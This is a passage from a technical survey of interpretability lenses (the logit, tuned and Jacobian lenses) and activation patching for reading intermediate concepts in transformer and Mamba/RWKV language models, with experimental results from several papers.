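The newest follow-up, *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026), relies on activation patching rather than the logit lens for its main result. In activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another and check how the output changes. Qian and Scherrer chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time.

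A change in the output could mean that the copied state carried the sentence's meaning or just the choice of language. To tell these apart, Qian and Scherrer repeated the test with a state from an unrelated sentence. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying at layer 16 made many outputs switch to English. It raised the output's overlap with the correct English translation by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale, whether the state came from the right sentence or the unrelated one. The right sentence did clearly better only from layer 17. A reading test with four possible answers gave the same boundary. Copying from a run that had answered correctly gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16, about the same as guessing, and 71 percent at layer 17.

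When the good prompt asked for another language, such as Russian, the copied state usually began to affect the output language at layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in the other two models. In Qwen3.5-9B, English came at layer 18, content at layer 19, and the final language at layer 28. In Llama-3.1-8B, they came at layers 13, 14, and 24, but the change was gradual, so the first two stages are harder to separate.

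Qian and Scherrer also applied the logit lens to the same prompts in Gemma, and the results mostly agreed. When the model translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had at most 10 percent of the probability up to layer 23, 38 percent at layer 24 and 97 percent at layer 33. When it translated into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the probability of common English words rose from about 1 percent at layer 16 to 47 percent at layer 22 and then fell.

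Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model starts with English as a default and settles on the final language later. This is plausible, but the English results came from copying states out of prompts that asked for English. They show that an English instruction takes effect earlier than a Russian one, but don't quite show that a translation into Russian passes through English. The evidence for that comes from the lens readings, though in the Nynorsk case the source sentence was already in English. The experiment also changed only the last position of the prompt, so the sentence's meaning could have been present at other positions well before layer 17.

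Still, patching shows that a copied state changes what the model writes, which a lens reading cannot show. But patching takes far more compute. The patching experiments took about 16,500 GPU-hours, while a lens reading requires little more than one extra matrix multiplication.

### Where the lens fails

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar in design to GPT-2. nostalgebraist had already noticed the problem with GPT-Neo and tried including the model's last layer in the lens, which helped only partly.

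In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In those cases the logit lens shows the word the model has just read, rather than the word it might produce next, as it usually does for GPT-2. A researcher who didn't know this could mistake the repeated input token for a prediction.

Even when the lens's readings look sensible, they can give certain tokens too much probability on average. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large amount of text and compared them with the average of the model's output probabilities. If the lens gives "the" 20 percent on average and the model gives it 5 percent, the lens is biased towards "the". In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the divergence between the average outputs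 of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models was 0.0068 bits.

One likely cause is that the lens sets the later layers to zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every text, the model can rely on that vector as a constant, but the lens leaves it out. Belrose and colleagues also found that a few entries of the hidden state vary far more than the others, and that which entries these are differs between layers. A lens suited to the last layer can therefore give too much weight to an entry that serves another purpose in an earlier layer.

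A hidden state can hold information that no token represents. Suppose the hidden state in the worked example had a fourth entry that every token's vector multiplied by zero. It could record that the text is a quotation, or hold something that a later attention head uses. The lens could not show what the entry represented, but the entry would still affect the normalisation. With a fourth entry of 18, the probability of "Paris" after layer 2 would fall from 79 to 54 percent, although its lead over "London" in the unnormalised scores would not change. A flat distribution in an early layer may therefore reflect other information in the hidden state rather than the lack of a prediction for the next token.

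Tokens can also be too coarse. He and colleagues give the example "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", where the lens ranks "bug" far above "insect". A person can guess which sense of "bug" applies, but the score doesn't distinguish between them because both senses share one vector in W_U. Conversely, synonyms and translations have separate vectors, so a single idea can appear as several competing predictions.

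### High scores and beliefs

The 2020 post describes the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step. The word isn't literal. A high score for a token at some layer tells us about the hidden state and W_U, but the model may never use that information.

Belrose and colleagues show that, because of bias, a series of lens readings does not behave like a series of beliefs. Suppose a weather forecaster's morning estimates of the chance of rain average 60 percent, and the evening estimates for the same days average 30 percent. Anyone who knew this could make money in the long run by betting against the morning forecasts, so they can't be a sensible summary of the evidence available in the morning. Similarly, if a biased lens gives "the" too much probability at layer 10, an observer can predict that the figure will tend to fall in later layers without learning anything about the text.

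A low score also does not show that the model lacks the information. The word "plasma" ranked poorly through most of GPT-2's layers, but the model could not have copied the word if it had lost it. Kongmanee (2025) notes in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* that a layer from which the lens gets the wrong answer may still contain the right one in some other form, which a classifier trained on the hidden states might find.

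A high score can also belong to a word that the model does not output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracks a word through the 28 layers of a model instructed not to use it. The word's probability was almost zero up to layer 21 and then began to rise, whether or not the model obeyed. It peaked around layer 25 and then fell in the runs where the model obeyed, but kept rising in the runs where it disobeyed. Someone who looked only at the rise before layer 25 could easily have concluded that the model would use the word in every run.

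## Correcting the lens for changes between layers

Some of the logit lens's errors come from treating an early hidden state as if it were already in the final layer's format. One fix is to convert the hidden state before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. The two main ways to choose the conversion can give quite different readings of the same hidden state. The tuned lens, published in 2023, uses the conversion that best predicts the model's final output. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses the average effect that a small change in the hidden state has on the final layer.

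### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens as a remedy for the bias they had measured in the logit lens. For layer l it is

TunedLens_l(h) = LogitLens(A_l h + b_l)

where A_l is a square matrix and b_l is a vector. Both are the same for every text. The vector b_l stands in for whatever the later layers add on average, which the logit lens leaves out. The matrix A_l can rotate and stretch the hidden state, so that a direction meaning "Paris" at layer 10 lines up with the vector for "Paris" in W_U.

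To find A_l and b_l, the researchers froze the model, ran text through it, and adjusted the two to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. Each lens started as a plain logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses trained in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The lens keeps the model's unembedding matrix, so there are far fewer parameters to learn. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, A_l has about 17 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix would have about 525 million per layer.

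The tuned lens predicts text much better than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Perplexity was lower with the tuned lens throughout the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, and it varied less between models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens had done badly, the tuned lens had far less bias and gave plausible predictions at much earlier layers.

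A lens trained on one model also works on fine-tuned versions of that model. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA-13B and applied it to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. Its predictions diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text more than those of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on a set of chat conversations the two lenses did not differ significantly.

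They also used the tuned lens to measure how hard a question is for a model, by finding the layer after which the top prediction stops changing. In Pythia-12B, questions whose top prediction settled in late layers tended to be ones the model had learned late in training. This relationship was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. Belrose and colleagues also fed the series of tuned lens readings from all layers to standard outlier detectors, which distinguished prompts containing a malicious instruction from normal ones almost perfectly on 5 of 9 tasks. But a simpler method that used the hidden states of one middle layer did as well or better on all but one task.

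### Can a trained lens run ahead of the model?

A trained lens might compute an answer that the model has not yet computed. Suppose the hidden state at layer 10 encodes "France" and "capital", and the model doesn't retrieve the city's name until layer 20. With enough training, the lens could learn to produce "Paris" from the information at layer 10, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had computed the answer by that layer.

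Belrose and colleagues give two replies. First, they train the lens to match the model's own predictions rather than the real next word. If the model wrongly predicts "Lyon", a lens that outputs "Paris" gets a worse score, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

The other reply is a causal test. They searched for the direction in the hidden state that changes the lens's output most when the component along it is replaced by its average. They then looked for the next most important direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. They erased each direction from the model's hidden states and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In Pythia-160M, they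 also checked whether the two outputs changed in the same way, for example by both moving towards "dog". The tuned lens agreed with the model somewhat better than the logit lens did at every layer.

These replies don't fully answer the objection. The training target keeps the lens from adding information that the finished model lacks, but the finished model includes every layer after layer 10, and the lens scores better if it predicts what those layers will compute. The causal test would not detect this either. In the example, both the lens and the model depend on "France", so erasing it would change both outputs, even though the lens had mapped "France" directly to "Paris".

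Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that this happens in practice. They trained a tuned lens for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave the model a question whose answer, "red", it could reach only by identifying the planet Mars. From 38 percent of the way through the network onwards, the tuned lens gave "red" as its top word, with "Mars" lower in the ranking or absent. In roughly the first third of the network, nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from b_l, which is the same for every text, so the tuned lens probably predicts better there mainly because it has learned the model's average output.

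According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tuned lens addresses what a model is likely to predict, not what it is computing. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) shows that this can matter for steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to push the model towards some answer. Steering works much better at some layers than at others. The paper tested it at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B on five kinds of question, then compared the best layer with the layer chosen with each lens. The logit lens gave the best layer or one close to it for four of the five kinds, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. For analogies, the layer chosen with the tuned lens was three layers too early, and steering there had 8 percent of the effect it had at the best layer.

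Training a lens also doesn't guarantee more interpretable readings. *LatentLens* (2026) applies both the logit lens and the tuned lens to the positions where language models process parts of an image. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one combination of models and lowered it in the other three.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is meant to convert the hidden state without predicting what comes next. Changing one entry of the hidden state at layer l and position t by a tiny amount, then running the rest of the model, slightly changes every entry of the final hidden state, both at that position and at later ones. Dividing these changes by the original change gives one column of a matrix, and repeating this for every entry gives the whole matrix, called the Jacobian. In practice, a program calculates it exactly with the same backward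 pass that training uses.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the general effect of the hidden state with whatever the model happens to be doing in that prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore average:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

The prompts were 128 tokens long and similar to pretraining text. The lens is then

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

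The corrected lens is the same as the logit lens when J_l is the identity matrix, meaning that a change at layer l reaches the final layer unaltered. At the final layer itself, a change is already unaltered and has no effect on later positions, so the average is a multiple of the identity, and normalisation removes the multiple. The definition requires only derivatives, so it also applies to recurrent models such as Mamba.

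The toy model that completed "The capital of France is" shows how the three lenses differ. In the variant that misled the logit lens, layer 1 shifted its output from (5, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 5), and layer 2 shifted it back before adding (−4, 4, 6). Suppose that layer 2 adds this same vector on every text. Its Jacobian is then just the matrix that undoes the shift, because the derivative of a constant is zero. A perfectly trained tuned lens undoes the shift too, but also learns the constant. After layer 1, the lenses give:

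| Lens | Vector before normalisation | "the" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 1, 5) | 4% | 87% |
| Jacobian lens | (5, 1, 1) | 70% | 7% |
| Tuned lens | (1, 5, 7) | 3% | 79% |

The model's final probability for "Paris" is 79 percent. The tuned lens predicts this exactly, the logit lens comes close by accident, and the Jacobian lens is far off. But the Jacobian lens correctly shows that layer 1 favours "the" and that "Paris" comes from layer 2.

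The two corrections can differ in more than the constant. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's request. A map fitted to a model's later states captures what usually follows when the model is processing something about basketball, for example, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of adding an infinitesimal amount of "basketball", which is too little to trigger that further processing.

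Suppose the hidden state's value along some direction is 0 in half of all texts and 10 in the other half, and a later neuron adds 1 to the score of "Paris" whenever the value is above 5. A straight line fitted to this data rises by 0.1 per unit, so a trained map would use the direction to predict "Paris". The derivative is zero at both 0 and 10, so the average Jacobian would leave the direction out. This keeps the lens from predicting what later layers have yet to compute, but it can also make the lens miss a real effect.

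The result depends on how the values are distributed. If they followed a normal distribution around 5 with a standard deviation of 5, the fitted slope and the average derivative would both be about 0.08. Stein's lemma guarantees that the two agree for normally distributed inputs, and Yan and colleagues used it to analyse the Jacobian lens as an approximate regression. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer hidden states are far from normally distributed, because a few entries are vastly larger than the rest.

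Ostrow and colleagues also point out that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any single one of them. They therefore worked out which directions survive the averaging. The size of the lens's response to a direction v is

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

where a is the average size of the effect on the final layer, ρ_τ measures how well the effects at different later positions agree, and ρ_c measures how well they agree between contexts. If a direction pushes the final state one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the other half, ρ_c is zero and the lens doesn't respond to it at all, however much the model uses it. On held-out text in four open models, the directions that the lens favoured were more consistent on these measures than random ones. The lens should therefore be good at finding things like a document's topic, which affects many later words in a similar way,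 and bad at finding things whose effect depends heavily on context.

### Recovering unspoken steps

To compare the lenses, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The tasks included two-step factual questions, arithmetic, translation, rhyming and misspelled words. The researchers counted a concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of k into one score.

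The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. It beat the logit lens narrowly on the factual questions and the association set, and by a wide margin on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on the association and rhyming prompts. For those prompts, the researchers read the lens at a full stop or a line break, where the next token is little guide to what the model is working on.

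On the Mars question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" across the layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" at about the same layers, but before 58 percent of the way through the network it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". A separate example used Claude Opus 4.5 and the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last position, the Jacobian lens ranked 21 at the top first, then 42 about eight percent of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

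Nanda notes that most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on these tests comes from including effects on later positions. Versions that used only the effect on the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens. In his example, the model retrieves facts such as "basketball" as soon as it processes the name "Michael Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The word may well come later, so the Jacobian lens can pick it up.

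Much smaller models have given similar results. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, applies both lenses to Gemma-3-4B on a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and had it as the top concept from layer 22 to layer 24, while the logit lens didn't show a spider until after layer 26. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives a more extreme, hand-picked example, in which a model was told to think of a sport without naming it. At a middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 54 percent, while the logit lens showed pieces of punctuation at about 0.1 percent.

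Some reported gains are smaller than they appear. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the Jacobian lens found more answers that the model Minerva-7B had suppressed than the logit lens did. An answer counted as found if it ranked in the top ten. Four answers that the logit lens missed ranked 8 or 9 with the Jacobian lens and 17 to 21 with the logit lens. With a cut-off of 25, both lenses would have found all four.

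### Swapping one concept for another

A lens might reveal "spider" without the model making any use of that direction. To test this, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues replaced one concept with another inside the hidden state. Each token has its own direction at each layer, given by its row of the matrix W_U J_l. Suppose a hidden state contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.5 units of the "ant" direction. The researchers change these to 0.5 and 3, leave everything perpendicular to both directions alone, and let the model continue. In matrix form, with V holding the two directions as columns and V⁺ its pseudoinverse, the new hidden state is

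h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

and σ swaps the two entries of c. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two directions are usually not perpendicular.

When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", it answered 6. On 50 two-step factual questions, swapping a concept for a random one from the same category produced the new concept's answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using directions from the logit lens or tuned lens worked less often in all three models.

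Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17 percent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the concept swap had worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether other representations of a concept have the same effect as these directions. They took the average hidden state for prompts that implied a concept, subtracted the average for all concepts, and split the result into a combination of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part contained only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 questions, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from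 influencing the lens directions in later layers, swapping it changed the answer on only 6 percent.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another in prompts that asked different things about it, such as a country's capital or language. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept had barely been present in the lens, so the model may have represented it in some other way.

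### What the lens misses

In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens's output is mostly noise. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain anything the model could put into words. The lens might miss it, because the average Jacobian has to span most of the network. To look for a change without using the lens, they mixed the input vectors of two country names and followed the hidden state from layer to layer. In early layers it varied smoothly with the mixture, but from about 38 percent of the way through the network it settled close to one country or the other. So something does change near the depth where the lens starts working, but this doesn't prove that earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

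The lens also has only one direction for each token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate entries that the reader has to connect. Anthropic's researchers propose some extensions to longer phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also addresses this problem. Even a readable list shows little about how its entries relate. It could include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing which belongs to which.

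A concept can also be absent from the lens while the model is using it. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that Claude can track the length of a line of text. When the task was to continue a passage with the same line width, the Jacobian lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt, yet the model broke its lines in about the right place. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines.

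A word may also appear in the lens when it is irrelevant to the task. "Spanish" appeared while the model read a Spanish passage, whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer to a question about a famous author in the passage's language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. This is an important caution for safety audits, where Anthropic has also used the lens.

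### The outside review and the GPT-2 test

Nanda found the paper's main claims convincing and, with two students, tried to reproduce them on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged over 25 prompts and skipped the first four tokens of each, because those tokens had unusually large hidden states. The translation and misspelling tests worked. Scores on the association test were poor, but Nanda counts it as a success because relevant words ranked much higher than others and only one answer per question counted as correct. The rhyming and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is weaker than Claude.

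The two-step factual questions seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer directly always did better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. "France" and "Paris" may have similar directions, in which case swapping "France" for another country also swaps in part of that country's capital. Anthropic's comparison of depths is evidence against this explanation for Claude, but the Qwen experiment doesn't rule it out. The reproduction is therefore partial and leaves out some of the most impressive examples.

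The team also fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B, a model more than ten times as large, using only four prompts. This took about an hour on eight GPUs, and the results looked reasonable, though Nanda says the team did not check them thoroughly. Neuronpedia has since published Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. Its developers noticed that swaps are easily too strong in smaller models, and that applying them at fewer layers helps.

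The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in a test on GPT-2, the model on which the logit lens became known. An independent experimenter fitted the Jacobian lens to the small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) versions, then used 60 new prompts to compare how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would output next. In the small model, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested, and in the early layers it typically ranked the right token in the thousands. In the medium model, it did better at only 1 of 23 layers, by a single rank.

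By itself, this agrees with the original paper. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, behind the logit lens through most of the network, and they consider this desirable. They designed the lens to show intermediate concepts, such as "Mars" on the way to "red", and showing these lowers its score on a next-token test.

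The experimenter also scored the lenses on the next five tokens. This result is harder to dismiss, because the Jacobian lens is supposed to reflect what the model may say later. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave the later tokens a probability thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. In the medium model the gap was somewhat smaller, but it grew for tokens further ahead. This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens doesn't give sensible probabilities for upcoming text in these models. It is weaker evidence about how well the lens lists concepts, since many of the next five tokens in ordinary text are commas and words like "the", which a useful list of concepts would leave out.

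A poor fit for some reason other than too few prompts is the more plausible explanation. The experimenter got almost the same result with 150 sequences as with 30, and on Sonnet 4.5 the lens beat both rivals at recovering concepts with as few as 10 prompts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) likewise reports that in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, 100 prompts gave nearly the same geometry across layers as 1,000. Leaving out the first 16 tokens of each sequence improved the average rank of the right token in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. The lens still lost everywhere, but such large changes suggest that a few extreme hidden states were distorting the average.

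One of the experimenter's attempted repairs shows how misleading next-token rank can be. When the experimenter set all but the largest 1 percent of the entries in J_l to zero, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But its top-ranked token was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Its score had improved because it ranked common tokens highly regardless of the text.

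The GPT-2 test did not cover unspoken concepts, which the Jacobian lens is meant to find. Testing for them would require questions with a hidden intermediate step that GPT-2 can answer correctly, and these may be hard to find for such a small model.

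## Lenses in recurrent and state-space models

A transformer keeps its record of earlier text in the hidden states of earlier positions, which attention can look up. Modern recurrent models, such as RWKV and Mamba, have no attention. They have a residual stream like a transformer's, but they also keep a state that they update at each token, and a lens applied to the residual stream doesn't decode that state. In Mamba, a Jacobian lens fitted to the state usually finds more of the intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out than one fitted to the residual stream.

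### The residual stream and the state

Both kinds of model are stacks of blocks that add their outputs to the residual stream. Mamba is a state-space model, which means that each block updates its state and computes its output as follows:

s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + B_t x_t,  y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t

The block computes x_t from the residual stream at the current token, and s_{t−1} is the state from the previous token. A_t sets how much of the old state remains, B_t sets what the block writes into the state, and C_t sets what the block reads out of it. D_t lets some of the input bypass the state. The block then gates y_t, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

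The gates of an LSTM depend on the layer's own previous hidden state, so a program has to compute them one token at a time. In Mamba, A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the block's current input but not on its previous state. This makes the update linear in the state, so training can process many tokens in parallel. A standard LSTM also has no residual stream, since each layer passes its hidden state to the next.

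*A Survey of RWKV* (2024) describes each RWKV-4 block as having a time-mixing part, which combines information from different tokens, and a channel-mixing part, which works on each token separately. The formula in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) shows that time-mixing takes a weighted average over the text so far, in which a token's weight shrinks exponentially with distance. The model only needs to store the average's numerator and denominator as running totals. It multiplies both by the same fixed factor at every step, whereas the corresponding factor in Mamba, A_t, can change from token to token.

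The logit lens, the tuned lens and the original Jacobian lens all read the residual stream. None of them can read the state s_t directly, because it has a different number of entries from the residual stream and so can't be multiplied by the unembedding matrix.

An example shows why the state's entries are also hard to interpret one by one. Suppose a block stores each fact by multiplying a value vector by a key vector and adding the resulting table of numbers to its state. "France" has the key (0.6, 0.8) and "Paris" the value (1, 2), while "Italy" has the key (0.8, −0.6) and "Rome" the value (3, 1). After both facts, the state is a table with the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1). None of these four numbers represents "Paris", but multiplying the table by the key for "France" gives (3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = (1, 2), the value for "Paris".

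Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found that small Mamba models trained to recall pairs of tokens work in much this way. The raw state had no visible pattern, but the pairs from the prompt stood out when the researchers multiplied the state by the model's matrices to get a table of key tokens against value tokens. They also calculated that the required number of entries in the state is proportional to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of pairs therefore doubles the required state size, as does increasing the vocabulary from a thousand tokens to a million.

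### The older lenses on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested the logit lens and the tuned lens on three sizes of Mamba, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and on a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4. They had good reason to expect both lenses to work, since both need only blocks that normalise their input and add their output to a running total.

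The results resembled those for transformers. The tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. The logit lens did about equally well on Mamba and RWKV-4 in the later layers, but in the early layers its perplexity was much higher on Mamba, where both lenses tended to predict the token the model had just read.

Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A hidden state that has barely changed since the embedding points towards its own token's column in that matrix, so the lens returns that token. This explains the readings before the first block, but it can't fully explain why they persist, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both and its input token stopped being the leading candidate after a single layer. Mamba's early blocks must also change the hidden state too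 little, or in the wrong directions, to displace the input token.

Paulo and colleagues showed that changing the state affects the output, though they didn't apply a lens to it. In RWKV-5, they took the difference between the states after "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to the state just before the model answered "Tell me a story about dogs". The model wrote a story in French. They added the vector only once, while steering usually adds a vector to the residual stream at every token. Steering both the state and the residual stream had less effect than the sum of the two separate effects, perhaps because changing the residual stream already alters the state. They suggested that future work try to read predictions from the state.

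### A Jacobian lens for the state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied lenses to the recurrent state s_t of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. The Jacobian lens is easier to adapt than the logit lens because the derivative of the final hidden states with respect to s_t exists whatever the size of s_t. Averaging this derivative over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix that converts the state into a vector as wide as the residual stream. The model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix can then turn that vector into token scores.

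A change to the state can affect the prediction through the current output y_t or through later states. Wang and Reid fitted one version of the lens that includes both routes and another that includes only y_t. Suppose the state is a single number that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each token, and each unit of it adds r to the final hidden states whenever the block reads it. The y_t-only version gives r, while the full version gives r + 0.9r + 0.81r and so on, a sum that approaches 10r as the text gets longer.

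Wang and Reid then tested the lenses on Anthropic's six sets of prompts with unspoken intermediate concepts. They scored how well each lens recovered the concepts, regardless of whether the model answered correctly. For each k from 1 to 100, they calculated the share of concepts that the lens ranked in its top k at any block. They plotted this share against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that the maximum is 1. A concept that ranks first at some block contributes 1, one with a best rank of 10 contributes about 0.5, and one that never reaches the top 100 contributes nothing.

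These are the results for Mamba-2, using the full version of the state lens. For the control in the last column, Wang and Reid shuffled the entries of the state before applying the lens.

| Task | State, Jacobian | Residual, Jacobian | Residual, logit | Residual, tuned | Shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.021 |
| Translation | 0.615 | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.056 |
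| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Misspellings | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.040 |

The state lens scores highest on all six tasks, and the shuffled control shows that this isn't just because the state has many entries. On poetry, though, it scores only 0.052 above the control, so it rarely finds the planned rhyme.

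The residual Jacobian lens is a weak baseline in Mamba-2. It does worse than both the logit lens and the tuned lens on translation, order of operations and poetry, although it beat both on every task in Claude and in the transformer Pythia-2.8B. On order of operations, the state lens leads the residual Jacobian lens by 0.335 but the tuned lens by only 0.129. The state still shows more than the residual stream in Mamba-2, but the comparison with the tuned lens is a better measure of how much more on that task.

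Wang and Reid report that, in the other models, the better of the two state lenses beat the residual Jacobian lens on five of the six tasks for Mamba-1 and for one version of Mamba-3, and on four for the other version. Choosing the better state lens separately for each task gives the state lenses a slight advantage in this comparison.

The state and the residual stream also complement each other. Both lenses produce vectors of the same width, so Wang and Reid scaled them to the same norm and added them. For Mamba-2, this raised the score on two-step facts to 0.679. The sum scored higher than either vector alone on every task except association, where the residual stream contributed so little that adding it slightly lowered the score.

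### How long a concept stays readable

Wang and Reid followed one concept through an unfinished sentence that refers to the US state with the Space Needle, then to that state's northern border, so that the model must name the country on the other side. Mamba-2 correctly continues with "Canada". Both lenses showed "Seattle" at the end of "Needle". With the state lens at block 28, "Seattle" ranked first from there to the end of the prompt. With the residual lens, "Seattle" was outside the top 100 at every block while the model processed "its northern border", and it ranked first again only at the last token.

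This is one selected prompt, and the question can be answered through "Washington" without using "Seattle". It shows that the state can keep a concept readable when the residual stream doesn't, but not that the model needed this concept for its answer. By contrast, on another question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became prominent in the residual stream near the end but never entered the state lens's top 100. The model still gave the right month number, 5.

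To get evidence that didn't depend on single prompts, Wang and Reid had the models read lists of 80 words. They counted how many words from the list so far were among the state lens's top five at any block, and averaged the counts over the last quarter of the list. The averages were 7.5 words for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for Mamba-3. With the residual lens in Pythia, the average was 2.1.

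These numbers depend heavily on how many blocks the researchers read. For Mamba-1, the average was only 0.3 when they read a small selection of blocks instead of 63. Reading more blocks makes random matches more likely, but chance alone doesn't explain the result. Five tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 at each of 63 blocks would include less than one of the words on average.

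The state may instead record only the kind of word, which is harder to rule out. One list contained 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. A state that recorded only "countries" could still put Canada and Norway in the top five. Counting countries that were not on the list would help to separate the two explanations.

The counts also don't measure the model's total memory. On that list, the lens found 6, 6, 5 and 9 words in Mamba-3 after 20, 40, 60 and 80 words, so most words were unreadable at each of these points. The model may actually have lost some of them. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites earlier work in which a token's influence on Mamba decayed exponentially with distance.

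### Editing the state

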